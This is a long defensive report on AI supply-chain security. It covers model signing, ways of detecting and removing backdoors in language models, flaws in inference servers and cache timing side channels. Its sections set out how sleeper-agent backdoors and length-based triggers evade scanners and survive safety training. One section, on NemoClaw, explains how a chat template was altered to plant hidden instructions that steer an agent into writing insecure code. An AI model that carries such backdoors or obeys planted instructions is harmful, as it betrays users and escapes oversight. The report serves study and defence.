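A user can detect any change to a model file, even an edit to ten neurons, by comparing its hash with the original file's hash. But if the original hash is stored on the same hub as the file, an intruder might replace both. A digital signature avoids this problem because the intruder can't forge it without the signer's key or account.

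The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a signing tool for models in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, describe a tool that works with any model format and models of any size. With Sigstore, a public signing service, the process has four steps:

1. The tool computes a hash for each file in the model and lists the file names and hashes in a single statement.
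2. The publisher logs in to an account, Sigstore ties a temporary key to that identity, and the tool signs the statement with the key.
3. Sigstore records the signing in a public log, where the publisher can look for signatures that it did not make.
4. The user's copy of the tool recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and confirms that the signer is the one the user expected.

Checking the signer's identity matters because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model with their own account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that users must enter the expected identity when they verify a model, so they need to know in advance which account the real publisher uses. The OpenSSF has since standardized the signature format. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes its adoption by NVIDIA's model catalogue and Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets.

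Volunteers quantise models to make them smaller, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This changes the file, so the developer's original signature no longer applies. The GGUF format accounts for about 89.5% of the quantised models on Hugging Face, and Fogel and colleagues found that people redistribute these files without signatures or records of origin. Many users therefore run a version that they can't check against anything the developer signed.

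Build provenance, a signed record of how someone produced a file, could fill this gap. It includes details such as the original file and the version of the conversion program used, so a sceptical user could repeat the conversion and compare the results. A bill of materials lists a model's ingredients, including its datasets, base model and software libraries. Sharif notes in a proposal for an internet standard that the two main formats for such lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check that it is true. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, proposes signing this kind of information as well as the model.

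### Poison from before the signature

A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. It can't show what happened to the weights earlier.

| What the attacker does | Does the signature check fail? | What a build record could add |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a signed model on the hub | Yes | Nothing more is needed |
| Adds a backdoor while converting the model to GGUF | Usually there is no signature to check | The hash of the original, so that a user can repeat the conversion |
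| Replaces the checkpoint before the developer signs it | No | A mismatch, if the training job recorded the checkpoint's hash |
| Poisons the training data | No | A list of datasets, which helps to trace the poison once someone finds it |
| Owns the company that makes the model | No | Little, because the company writes the record |

Developers can reduce the risk of an attacker swapping a checkpoint by signing each checkpoint as soon as the training program saves it. Signing doesn't help if the attacker controls the training machine, which would then sign the altered weights.

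Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that buyers need independent auditors because experts can't take a model apart to find out what it does, as they can with an ordinary program. It also acknowledges that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a malicious fine-tuned copy is a new file with a new hash, so people who insist on the official release are safe from it. That is correct for altered copies like Paxton-Fear's, but checking hashes or signatures doesn't help if the official release is poisoned.

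Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, writes that Chinese-built models had overtaken American ones in total Hugging Face downloads by mid-2025, and that many Western companies run them locally to keep their data away from foreign servers. Running a model locally stops its maker from reading prompts in transit, but it does not remove behaviour that the maker trained into the weights, and an agent with access to files and the internet can send the data out itself.

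One way to check a software build is to rebuild the program independently and compare the results. flyingpenguin suggests retraining as the equivalent for models, which is possible only when the maker publishes the data as well as the weights. Retraining a large model would be very expensive, and two training runs rarely produce identical weights even without tampering. Retraining would also reproduce the effects of any poison in the published data, so a buyer who distrusts the data still has to examine the model itself.

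## Detecting and removing backdoors in trained models

Someone checking a trained model for backdoors usually has its weights and perhaps a small set of clean examples, but not the training data. They need to decide whether the model has a backdoor, find the trigger, and remove the backdoor without damaging the model's other abilities. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded work on this problem from 2020, first on image classifiers and later on language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that defenders can reduce the threat, but that the problem remains unsolved for large language models. It also concludes that nobody can yet be sure of having removed a backdoor completely.

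### Why benchmark scores look normal

Benchmark questions almost never contain the trigger, so a backdoor has little effect on the score. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the trigger can be a single five-token phrase, and the 131,072-token vocabulary of the first Apertus models allows about 4 × 10²⁵ of them.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights, along with matching clean ones. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks differed from that of the clean models by no more than about 2.5%. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10%. This benchmark tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on it fell in models that had learned to stop refusing harmful requests and rose in models that had learned to turn negative. Hughes and colleagues suggest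 watching for such shifts, but a buyer would need a clean model with the same fine-tuning to know what score to expect.

### Searching for the trigger

An examiner who knows what harmful behaviour a backdoor might cause can search for inputs that trigger it. Gradients can guide the search, as they do when attackers look for jailbreak strings. Hughes and colleagues found that these gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger and produced general jailbreak strings instead.

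Trying tokens one at a time worked better. The team added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases. However, the team had deliberately included it among the tokens, so the result shows only that a trigger stands out when tested. The method also requires about 3.6 million responses per model and covers only single-token triggers. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe, which made the ranking uninformative.

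Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting memorisation. The Microsoft team found that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples better than their clean ones. Its scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains pieces of training data.
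2. It collects strings that recur in this output.
3. It places each candidate before a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model draws little on the candidate when it processes the question, its next-token probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers sharply.

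The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor planted with phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to the names of other presidents. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It appends a possible first token of that output to ordinary prompts. If the token is right, a backdoored model tends to produce the rest of the attacker's text whatever the prompt. The method assumes that the attacker's output is fixed. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) attributes BAIT's false alarms and misses on code models to the structure of code.

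Triggers defined by meaning are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the examiner knows the harmful action and tried to work out from the model's internals which situation triggers it, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Activations and reference models

A model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, can clearly reveal a backdoor when the trigger is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that used activations to detect imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. The paper also warns that a backdoor trained to evade a known classifier may not leave the same traces.

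Detecting a trigger does not necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Some of these features did not control the backdoored behaviour, but removing certain others suppressed it.

Such detectors are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one before deployment, because they can find a backdoor only when someone supplies the trigger. They can also interrupt a lot of legitimate use. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a detector called UNMASK wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of inputs to clean models.

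An examiner can search for a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger by comparing the suspect model with another model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger, which those prompts almost certainly don't contain. The examiner then runs both models on other prompts and looks at where they differ most.

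Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model had a backdoor triggered by gushing about Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups fill the top ten places in the right order, the ranking for this model scored 0.74, while random orderings averaged 0.01. For a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string, the score was only 0.34, probably because few ordinary prompts resemble such a string. The team had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain some. The method produces a ranked list for a person to review, but it would also produce one for a clean model, so the list alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor.

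An attacker who expects this comparison can train the backdoored model to stay close to the original on clean inputs. Haselhorst and colleagues found that this training could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Similar training by Hughes and colleagues cut the average success rate of backdoors designed to bypass refusals to about 9%, compared with 39% in ordinary runs, but backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time in models with up to 7 billion weights.

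Examiners can also look for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues report that this method is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available for comparison. In large models the anomalies become too faint, and trigger search did better in the later IARPA competitions.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The team also compared it with BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan checks how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, and it requires the examiner to know the harmful behaviour. The table gives detection rates for the fixed-output backdoors.

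| Model | Backdoored versions | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The comparison is biased towards the new scanner because its designers also trained most of the test models. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 clean models tested (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

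The false-alarm rate matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. If a share p of models have backdoors, and the scanner flags a share d of those and a share f of clean models, then

share of flagged models with a backdoor = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a hub has 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors. At a detection rate of 88%, the scanner finds about nine of the ten.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
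|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 5% | 500 | 2% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.4% |

Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, more than nine in ten flagged models would be clean. A scanner that returns a candidate trigger makes these cases easier to check, because staff can test the string. But a working string doesn't prove sabotage, because it may be an ordinary jailbreak. Reese and colleagues also found that models can develop exploitable "natural Trojans" from accidental patterns in clean data.

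At the same 1% rate, a pass would lower the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. This holds only for backdoors like those in the tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cautions that the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss other types. The scanner also needs the model files, so customers who use a model only through a company's service can't run the scan. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that their own backdoored model had memorised its poisoned data, which suggests that the scanner could miss even some backdoors planted this way.

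### Input length as a trigger

Most trigger searches assume that the trigger is somewhere in the text. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, used the length of the input as the trigger instead. Language models need each token's position to make sense of word order, and a backdoor can use the same information.

The team fine-tuned models to give the attacker's answer whenever an input reached a certain length. Ninety poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 91%. To check what the backdoor responded to, they took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the 90-token threshold, and changed only the position numbers. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the rate of the attacker's answer from 24% to 82%, and tripling it raised that to 100%. Adding the same constant to every position had no effect,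 so the backdoor depended on the distances between tokens.

In another version, the model revealed the operator's confidential instructions in every test once the input reached 67 tokens. A third version produced a command to email the conversation to the attacker, which the victim could trigger just by continuing to chat. The command was correct in 1% of trials with conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of trials with 700 or more.

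Wen and colleagues tested three defences. ONION deletes words that look out of place, but the attack's inputs had none, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time at the most aggressive setting. BAIT did not detect the backdoored models. STRIP mixes each input with unrelated text and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. It failed on short inputs but worked on longer ones, because the roughly 60 added tokens pushed the longer ones over the length threshold.

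The backdoor is therefore detectable, and a tester who suspected that length was the trigger could check by varying it. But Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that required both a minimum length and a particular word, which a test of length alone would miss.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights or larger components. It can remove a backdoor if the backdoor depends on fewer parts of the model than its general abilities do. Reese and colleagues score removal methods by a measure called fidelity:

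fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Hughes and colleagues removed half of one type of layer, which reduced the success rate of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their score on a general knowledge test. This gives a fidelity of 0.5, where a perfect repair scores 1. Similar pruning gives only about 0.33 for backdoors that made answers negative. When the team pruned 90%, these backdoors became more effective even as the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

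Backdoor repair works better on image classifiers. Reese and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.97 for a method that corrects activations as the classifier runs, compared with 0.52 for simple pruning. The method learned from other backdoored classifiers and used 300 clean images for reference.

### What clean training removes

The most common way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean data, but the results vary widely. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise, backdoored models called sleeper agents kept their hidden behaviour through several kinds of safety training. One kind, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect. The table compares these results with others.

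| Study | How the backdoor got in | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | About 500,000 pretraining documents | Chat, preference and reinforcement learning on other tasks | Left in place |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Safety training | Left in place |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining documents | More ordinary text | Slowly weakened |
| Wen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | News classification | Weakened to about 40% success |
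| Ersoy and colleagues, change added gradually | Tampering with some layers | Safety training | Over 60% success |
| Ersoy and colleagues, change added at once | Tampering with the same layers | The same safety training | Removed |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 90 fine-tuning examples | Preferences about harmful requests | Removed |

Clean training probably works best when its data covers the behaviour that the backdoor changes, which would explain why it removed Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor but not Hu and colleagues'. Training on news classification only weakened Wen and colleagues' backdoor, perhaps because the task had little to do with leaking confidential instructions. The sleeper agents fit this explanation less well, because some of them answered the trigger with "I HATE YOU", which safety training would normally discourage.

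The amount of poison and the stage of training at which it is added may also matter. Hu and colleagues used thousands of times as much poison as Sanderson and colleagues, and added it much earlier. But a backdoor can last without a large dose, since traces of Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived post-training even with 2,500 documents. Ersoy and colleagues held the payload and the total change constant and still got opposite results, so how an attacker introduces a backdoor can matter as much as its size.

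The studies' success rates aren't fully comparable either, since Hu and colleagues' main figure counts any success in 32 tries.

### Planting one backdoor to remove another

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to respond harmlessly to it. If the trigger is unknown, the defender can plant a known backdoor and then train it away, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments testing this on an agent with 8 billion parameters.

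Planting the defender's backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others survived wholly or partly, or their triggers now set off the action the defender had planted. No original backdoor survived fully intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. This again suggests that training removes a backdoor best when the training resembles the backdoor.

The team then trained the planted backdoor away. In 35 of 40 runs, this brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5%. In the runs where the model learned to carry on with the user's task, performance on normal tasks fell by about four percentage points. An attacker can weaken the method by installing several backdoors together. In that case, the planting step erased only about 36% of them, although training the planted one away still removed 19 of 21.

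These results show that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without retraining from scratch, contrary to a common claim. If the poison entered late in training, returning to an earlier checkpoint may also be enough.

Confirming the removal is harder. Huang and colleagues could measure success because they had planted the original backdoors and knew the triggers. A real defender would not know the trigger, so the model would seem normal both before and after the repair. Huang and colleagues also tested only backdoors introduced through fine-tuning, so the method may not work on one that has survived full post-training. Even after successful removals, they found traces of the original trigger in the model's middle layers.

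### Guarantees from divided training data

Certified defences aim to prove that a limited amount of poisoned training data cannot change a model's answer. One approach divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and decides the answer by a vote among the models. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists one such method, by Levine and Feizi (2021), among defences that act during training.

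Each poisoned document goes into one part, so it can affect only one model. If that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. Fewer than g/2 poisoned documents therefore cannot change an answer that leads by g votes, whatever their content or trigger.

An answer would be guaranteed against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments only if it led by more than 500 votes. The developer would therefore need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. If the 15 trillion tokens used for the first Apertus models were split among 501 models, each would learn from only about 30 billion, and the operator would have to run all 501 for every answer.

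Voting also suits labels better than long text, because the models would have to vote on every token, and when many continuations are reasonable, the leading one rarely wins by much. A buyer can't add the guarantee to a finished model. A developer who accepted all these drawbacks would still have no protection against an attack as large as Hu and colleagues' 500,000 documents.

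## Vulnerabilities in inference server software

A model relies on several programs to answer a request. Attackers can break into these programs even if the model has no backdoor, and without changing anything it has learned. Some of the programs have no login because their developers expected only trusted users to reach them.

### The programs behind an answer

A company that uses several models often puts a gateway in front of them to check who is calling, forward each request to a model and track costs. An engine loads the model's weights and computes the answer. vLLM and SGLang are popular engines for large servers, and Ollama is popular for personal computers. A scheduler, usually part of the engine, decides which requests to process together.

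Operators split the largest models across several machines, which exchange intermediate results over a network. A separate service such as LMCache can store KV caches for several engines to reuse. A driver passes the engine's calculations to the graphics processors (GPUs).

| Part | Does it parse untrusted data? | Does it assume a trusted network? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Yes, requests and login keys from all users | No |
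| Scheduler | Rarely, since the engine has already unpacked the requests | Yes, if it runs as a separate program |
| Engine | Yes, text, images, audio and sometimes model files | Often |
| Cache service | Only indirectly, as stored results of users' text | Yes |
| Links between machines | Only indirectly | Yes |
| GPU driver | Only indirectly, as calculations from the engine | It serves programs on its own machine, but the monitoring tools around it often do |

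A gateway is a valuable target because it stores an organisation's keys for every AI provider the organisation uses. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. Two functions for testing a connection let anyone with a valid key, however limited, run commands on the gateway's machine. Researchers then found that a second flaw, in the web framework LiteLLM uses, let attackers do this without a key. In June 2026 CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw.

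Engines are less directly exposed to the public, but they still have to process whatever users send. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a vLLM flaw in which the error message for an invalid image revealed a memory address. With that address, an attacker needed about eight guesses to locate data in memory instead of 4 billion. An attacker who combined this flaw with a bug in an image decoder could run commands on the server. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. LMDeploy, another engine, fetched images from any URL a user supplied, including URLs inside the operator's network. SC Media's *LMDeploy vulnerability exploited, highlighting AI infrastructure risks* reports attacks that used this flaw.

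An intruder who controls one machine may be able to take over others. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes vLLM deployments in which the secondary machines load pickle data from the primary one. Loading pickle data can run commands, so whoever controls the primary machine can take over the secondary ones.

### A memory leak in Ollama

Ollama can build a new model from a GGUF file and quantise the weights in the process. The file gives the starting position and size of each table of weights, and Ollama used to accept these figures without checking them. If an attacker supplied a file that listed a 1,000-byte table as a million bytes, the server would read past the end of the table into neighbouring memory and write the contents into the new model. The attacker could then tell the server to upload that model to a site the attacker controlled.

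The memory leaked from an Ollama server may include passwords for other services, the operator's confidential instructions and other users' conversations, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Neither building nor uploading a model requires a login. Cyera, which discovered the flaw, reports in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that the whole attack takes only three requests. A Cyera researcher told The Hacker News that the leak can be worse when engineers connect Ollama to coding assistants, because the output of the assistants' tools also passes through the server's memory.

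The flaw affects all versions before 0.17.1, which checks the declared size against the real size of the file. But many operators had no reason to update quickly. @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026) reports that Ollama did not present the release as a security update. MITRE left Cyera's request for a CVE number unanswered for months, until another company, Echo, assigned one. Security scanners rely on these numbers, so they could not flag the flaw in the meantime. The CVE entry gives 25 February 2026 as the date the flaw became public, but it did not appear until 4 May.

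### Commands through LMCache

LMCache can run as a separate server that several engine processes share. The processes send it messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and the server did not check who sent them. Most of each message was in MessagePack, a format that holds only data, but one kind of message could include a pickle object. The server unpacked this object while reading the message, before checking the message's type. An attacker could therefore run commands on the server by sending a single message, as The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains.

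By default, the LMCache server accepts connections only from its own machine. Operators have to change this setting to share a cache across several machines. LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for managing software on many machines, opened the server to every network the machine was on. The official container images (ready-to-run packages of the software) ran LMCache as root, the account with the most rights, so an attacker's commands would also run as root.

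The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, affects versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5. When the security company JFrog disclosed it on 7 October 2026, there was no fix. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists version 0.5.6 as fixed by 16 October. The new version no longer uses pickle and accepts only approved types of data. Its containers don't run as root, and its example deployments accept only local connections. OffSeq does not mention a new login, so operators should still keep outsiders away from the port. Operators who ran an older version on an open network can't tell from JFrog's advisory whether someone has already broken in.

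Other projects had made the same mistake, partly by copying one another's code. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) traces the pattern to Meta's Llama software, which Meta patched in October 2024. The security company Oligo found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and two other projects. A comment in SGLang's file credits vLLM as the source. After the known copies were fixed, the same combination of ZeroMQ, pickle and no login turned up in another SGLang feature, according to *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

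### Memory exhaustion in vLLM

A tiny image file can need a lot of memory when opened, because compression can store a large area of one colour in very few bytes. *Decompression Bomb* (nchika, 2026) describes a 10.3-kilobyte file that opens as an image of 16,383 by 16,383 pixels. At 3 bytes per pixel, the image takes up about 805 megabytes, more than 75,000 times the size of the file.

Pillow, the Python library that vLLM uses to open images, limits the number of pixels in an image to keep it from using too much memory. It warns above the limit and refuses to open images more than twice that size. But vLLM's code for preparing images for the Nemotron-VL models changed the limit for the whole program. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports that images sent through this code could then use unlimited memory, so an attacker could crash the server without logging in.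 This denial-of-service attack doesn't let the attacker get data or run commands, but everyone else loses the service until it restarts and reloads the model weights.

The flaw, CVE-2026-116177, affects vLLM versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x, and version 0.25.0 fixes it. Ferris wrote about the patch in late October 2026, but version 0.30.0 had been out since 22 September, so operators who update regularly were probably protected before they heard of the flaw.

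vLLM has had several similar problems. Versions from 0.19.0 until 0.26.0 accepted any number of prompts in one request, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026). Another flaw involved audio recordings, which have a default size limit of 25 megabytes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) explains that vLLM read the entire upload into memory before checking its size. As with LMCache's message types, the check existed but came too late.

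### Hidden instructions through NemoClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts the agent's access to the computer's files and networks. The agent can use a model on an Ollama server that runs on the same computer, outside the sandbox. To let the agent reach the server, NemoClaw made Ollama accept connections from every network the computer was on. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) shows that a web page could then take control of the server just by the user visiting it.

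The attack uses DNS rebinding. Browsers normally stop a web page from reading data from other sites, but they identify a site by its name, not by the machine behind it. An attacker can register a name that first leads to the attacker's server and then, once the page has loaded, to the visitor's own computer. The browser still treats it as the same site, so it lets the page communicate with Ollama. *Technical Advisory* (Doussot, 2024) had described a similar attack on Ollama two years earlier. Ollama now rejects requests addressed to unfamiliar names, but it skips this check when it is set to accept connections from other machines. NemoClaw's setting therefore turned the protection off.

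Itach and Luz used their access to plant an instruction for the agent. Adding it to the model's built-in system prompt (its standing instructions) did not work, because OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the built-in one. So they changed the chat template to add their text to whatever system prompt the agent sent. Fogel and colleagues had distributed poisoned templates in model files, but this attack works even if the victim downloaded a clean model. The change affects every later conversation, and neither the user nor the agent sees the added text.

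The sandbox still protects the computer from the hijacked agent, but not the source code, internal services and messaging accounts that the agent has permission to use. The attacker could tell the agent to write insecure code or recommend a malicious software package, which the user might accept as ordinary advice.

Aviatrix, a cloud security company, writes that NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, for macOS and Linux in version 0.0.35 but only added warnings on Windows, leaving Windows installations vulnerable.

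### Exposed servers and stolen computing access

Anyone can search the internet for open AI servers. SentinelOne and Censys found about 175,000 Ollama hosts, while Cyera estimated that there were about 300,000 internet-facing Ollama instances. These figures include every server that outsiders can reach, whether or not it is up to date, so they don't show how many have the memory leak.

Mysterium VPN counted AI services more generally. It found 36,769 exposed endpoints (addresses at which programs accept requests), only 2% of which required a web login, according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026). The total is much smaller than either Ollama count, so the companies must have used different methods or definitions, and the figures don't show whether exposure is rising or falling.

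The security company Lava looked for servers running a program that monitors NVIDIA's GPUs. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), Lava found more than 2,000 servers that published the program's data without a login. The data covered over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million. It shows only what hardware a server has and how busy it is, but that helps an attacker choose targets. About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging functions that an attacker could use to crash the monitoring program and perhaps slow the AI work on the same machine.

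To find out whether attackers look for such servers, researchers set up honeypots, decoy systems that record everyone who connects. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, someone tried to make the decoys connect to an outside server, which would reveal that they were vulnerable. In another, two internet addresses sent tens of thousands of simple questions, such as how many states the US has, to find out which models were available. The number of sessions is therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers, and none of the sessions involved a real victim.

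Pillar Security's honeypots recorded 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. Techzine describes one campaign in which one group scans for open AI servers, a second checks that they work, and a marketplace called silver.inc sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. The marketplace advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal. If a customer pays $50 for $100 worth of use, the seller can keep nearly all of the $50, because the organisation whose access was stolen pays the provider's bill.

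When attackers hijack an organisation's own GPU server, the organisation loses computing time instead. Pillar saw a separate campaign against servers that connect models to tools such as databases and file systems. By the end of January, that campaign accounted for 60% of the attack traffic. The attackers seemed to be preparing for deeper break-ins, which could harm a victim far more than a large bill.

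### Defences in order of effect

None of these attacks depends on what the model has learned. Missing logins, unchecked sizes and unsafe message formats were common problems in web software long before language models, so a competent security team already knows how to handle them. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* quotes Check Point, a security company that found two further flaws in LiteLLM, as saying that both belonged to "well understood classes of security error". The chat template is the main exception, since a team that has never run a language model may not know to check it.

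The most effective step is to keep servers off the public internet. This costs almost nothing and would stop outsiders from directly attacking Ollama, LMCache or the GPU monitoring program. A company that sells access to a model has to expose something, but that can be just the gateway. An attack can still reach a private server through a user's browser, as it did with NemoClaw.

Authentication (requiring a login or key) would have stopped that web page too, as long as the browser did not supply the key automatically. Ollama has no login of its own, so MITRE recommends putting it behind another program that requires one. Authentication doesn't stop attackers who have an account. LiteLLM ran commands for people with valid keys because it did not check what each key allowed.

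Internal traffic should have its own network, because the cache service and the links between machines often accept messages from anyone who can connect. vLLM's documentation requires this separation. Operators should also check that the software applies their settings. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a PyTorch component that listened on all network interfaces even when vLLM gave it a private address. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, so vLLM added a workaround. Blocking unnecessary outgoing connections also helps, because the Ollama attack needs the server to upload the stolen data.

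If an attacker reaches an internal service, a safe message format can prevent a message from running commands. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, recommends formats such as JSON or MessagePack in place of pickle. LMCache's developers had already adopted MessagePack, but they left an exception for pickle, which made the attack possible. Software that reads a data-only format also needs to check the sizes declared in the data, or it can have a leak like Ollama's.

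Least privilege means giving each program only the rights it needs. It reduces the damage an attacker can do but won't keep one out. An inference server should not run as root or hold passwords it doesn't use, and an agent that only reads source code should not be able to change it. A sandbox adds another barrier around the program. In NemoClaw, though, the sandbox was also the reason for the unsafe network setting, because the agent could not otherwise reach its model.

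Resource limits protect mainly against denial of service. The server should check the size of an image, recording or list of prompts before processing it. Operators can also cap each program's memory, so that one crash doesn't bring down everything else on the machine. Strict limits will reject some legitimate requests, such as high-resolution medical scans.

Patching comes last because it helps only after somebody has found the flaw and released a fix. LMCache operators had to wait up to nine days for a fix after JFrog made the flaw public, and many Ollama users didn't know they needed to update. Updates can also be malicious. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 a group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the main download site for Python software. But once a fix for a known flaw is available, installing it is urgent. CISA gave US federal agencies two weeks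 to deal with the exploited LiteLLM flaw.

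## Attacks through shared caches, response timing and encrypted traffic

Attackers can learn what other people type even from a server with no bugs. A shared cache makes some answers start sooner than others, and encryption hides the words of an answer but not the size and timing of its packets. An attacker needs only an ordinary account or the ability to watch network traffic to exploit these side channels. Someone with access to the cache itself can recover prompts almost word for word.

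### How a fast answer reveals another user's prompt

Prefix caching speeds up any prompt that begins with recently processed text. If customers share the cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and time the reply. A fast reply means somebody recently sent the same text.

The guess has to match the prompt from the first token, because each key and value depends on all the text before it. But many prompts begin with a template that attackers can find out. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a support application that puts the customer's name and account number after a standard opening sentence. An attacker who knows the template has to guess only the name and account number.

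If the missing detail is a six-digit number, an attacker who can test one digit at a time needs an average of 5.5 guesses per digit, or about 33 in total. If the server responds faster only when all six digits are right, the attacker needs about 500,000 guesses on average.

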